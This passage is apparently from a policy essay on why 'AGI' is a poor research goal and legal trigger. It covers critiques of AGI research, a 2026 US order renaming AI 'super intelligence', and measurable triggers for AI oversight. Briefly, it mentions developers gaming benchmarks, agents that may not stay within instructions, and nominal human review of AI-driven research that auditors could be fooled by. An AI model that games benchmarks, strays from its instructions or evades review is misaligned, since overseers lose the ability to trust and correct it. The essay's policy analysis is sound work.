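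Researchers presume value-neutrality when they treat a goal as purely technical even though it involves social or ethical choices. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence as an example. Its weights don't reflect how much anyone cares about each environment, whereas Chollet's formula at least includes a term for this.

In a goal lottery, money, fashion or luck determines what researchers aim for. For example, neural networks recovered in the 2010s partly because suitable chips were available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are also wary of ARC-AGI, because publicity about such benchmarks encourages companies to chase high scores. This worry has some support, since developers are suspected of training models on similar games.

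Generality debt is named after technical debt, the shortcuts in software that take more work to fix later. A developer who promises a system that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for. A system meant for every environment also has no normal operating conditions for engineers to test it under, as a translation program does. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data, and success on data the model has not seen before.

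The last trap, normalised exclusion, is leaving out experts from other fields and the people a system affects. Image recognition software from several companies mistook Black people for gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years after its discovery in 2015. Research on very large models also excludes most universities, which cannot afford the computing power.

These problems are real, but the evidence that pursuing AGI makes them worse is weaker. The image recognition software was narrow AI, so its failure shows that exclusion does harm, but not that pursuing AGI has increased it. Bad experiments and the pursuit of benchmark scores are also common in research that has nothing to do with AGI. The link to AGI is clearest for generality debt, because AGI is meant to be general, whereas someone who builds a cancer-screening program has to say what it is for.

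### Whether a better definition would be enough

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals by many methods, and involve more communities and disciplines in choosing the goals. They suggest, for example, dividing computing power more evenly among approaches instead of using most of it for AGI.

The history of AGI supports the second recommendation. AGI was an unpopular goal in the early 2000s, and its supporters would have had more room to pursue it if other researchers had valued a variety of goals. Valuing variety today would likewise help researchers whose goals compete with AGI.

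Supporters of AGI can answer that the field needs a better definition rather than a different goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this view seriously. They cite Google DeepMind's levels of AGI as a thoughtful attempt at a definition, since Morris and colleagues separated disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that someone might keep AGI as a goal and still avoid the traps. But they think people usually choose AGI because they want a single vision for the field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also argue that the term now has cultural associations that careful researchers cannot remove, and that it draws attention away from what people need.

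The point about associations is convincing. Three years after DeepMind published its levels, Huang could still announce AGI without defining it. The alternative from Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is less convincing. If the field must have one overall goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI. Software that replaces bookkeepers benefits a firm's customers and harms its bookkeepers, so people who shared this goal could still disagree about whether to build it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues hope that democratic discussion could settle such conflicts, but such discussion could also settle what counts as AGI.

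### A destination that becomes vague

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving suggested a different way to think about the lack of consensus. He pointed out that a destination can be clear from far away and become vague as one approaches it.

On one view, AI researchers in 2007 did agree on a direction, though not on exactly what would count as AGI. The differences mattered little then because no system came close to meeting any common definition. Similarly, two people driving from Edinburgh to London can follow the same road for hours before it matters whether they mean the outer suburbs or Trafalgar Square. The differences became important only when models became good enough to meet some definitions but not others.

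Irving's comparison explains much of the dispute about Astra, but some differences, such as whether AGI must have feelings of its own, existed from the beginning. Different definitions can also require different research. A company that wants AI to do most paid work may be content to train it on millions of examples, but one that wants it to learn as efficiently as a person may need another method. Researchers with these two goals can share early work but must eventually take different approaches.

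The comparison also assumes that AI is getting closer to AGI, so it cannot be used as evidence that it is.

### Renaming artificial intelligence

The US government created a different kind of vagueness on 29 September 2026, when the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) renamed AI "super intelligence". Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the new name was already a term of art.

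President Trump's order directs agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" because the most advanced systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", according to the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. But the order keeps the old legal definition, so the new name also applies to systems that are not advanced. Trump also gave the United Nations a simpler reason, that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

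California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded the next day by ordering state agencies to keep the name "artificial intelligence", whatever the federal government calls the technology. In the order, reproduced in the Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*, he adds that a new name cannot hide a failure to deal with safety risks. Federal and California agencies may now use different names for the same program, but neither order changes which laws apply to it.

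The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the federal order places no duties on private companies and has no penalties. Trump has since gone further in public, posting in October that the White House considers anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY". In late November he said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. Neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), and a binding rule could face a legal challenge on free speech grounds.

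The order could matter more if it leads to a new legal definition, though only Congress can change the law. It gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a definition that reflects the advanced capabilities the order describes, and to say whether it should replace the legal definition of AI. Arnold & Porter note that the order does not specify that the proposal will be public. No report of its delivery seems to have appeared by early December.

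A legal definition of "super intelligence" will be difficult to draft. If it covers only very advanced systems and replaces the old definition of AI, ordinary software that screens job applicants might fall outside laws that now cover it. If it is as broad as the old definition, "super intelligence" will be another name for AI.

*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence. If the ban used the order's current definition, it would also outlaw spam filters. Trump promotes "super intelligence" and Sanders wants to prohibit it, but part of their apparent disagreement comes from using one name for different things. Irving's comparison does not explain this case, because the meaning became less clear when the government applied the name to something else, not when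 the technology approached superintelligence.

### What could replace AGI as a trigger for decisions

Companies and governments still need to decide when to slow down, check or restrict AI. More specific measures could trigger these decisions, although each would miss something:

| Measure | Decision it could trigger | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Requiring a safety review before release | Better training methods, and abilities that come from the harness |
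| Tests of dangerous abilities | Restricting access to a model | Dangers that nobody has thought to test for |
| AI's share of AI research | Auditing a developer or limiting its research | Harm from AI that does no research |
| Success rate on long tasks | Letting an agent work with less supervision | Whether the agent stays within its instructions |
| Employment and wages in exposed jobs | Paying for retraining or income support | Early warning, since people would already have lost work |

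Computing power is the easiest to check in advance. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bills from Sanders and Casar would pause systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Chinchilla needed about 6 × 10^23 operations, one-seventeenth of the limit. A model with ten times as many of both parameters and tokens would need about 6 × 10^25 and exceed the limit.

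But a fixed limit becomes less strict as methods improve. If training became three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a model that now takes 10^25 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, and its developer could build it without a review. Lowering the limit each year would help, but it would also catch more harmless models.

Tests of dangerous abilities avoid this problem because they measure the model itself. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on the day of the renaming order. According to Arnold & Porter, they committed to monitor their models' abilities in areas like cybersecurity and chemical threats, and to let independent outsiders check the controls. The agreement applies whether or not a model is AGI, so a company cannot avoid it by disputing the definition.

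A proposed law comes closest to the early warning system that Narayanan and Kapoor want. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking her FRONTIER Act bill to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The bill would need to define "little" with a number. Auditors could count the research decisions that people make, but a company might keep one person to approve thousands of decisions without reading them, so auditors would also have to check how often that person rejected or changed the AI's work.

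Specific triggers could miss a model that falls just below every limit but still changes the economy because it is fairly good at almost everything. AGI, though vague, does not have this weakness as a concept. To notice such a model, governments would also need to regularly review a model's whole range of abilities, for example with the profile that Burnell and colleagues propose.
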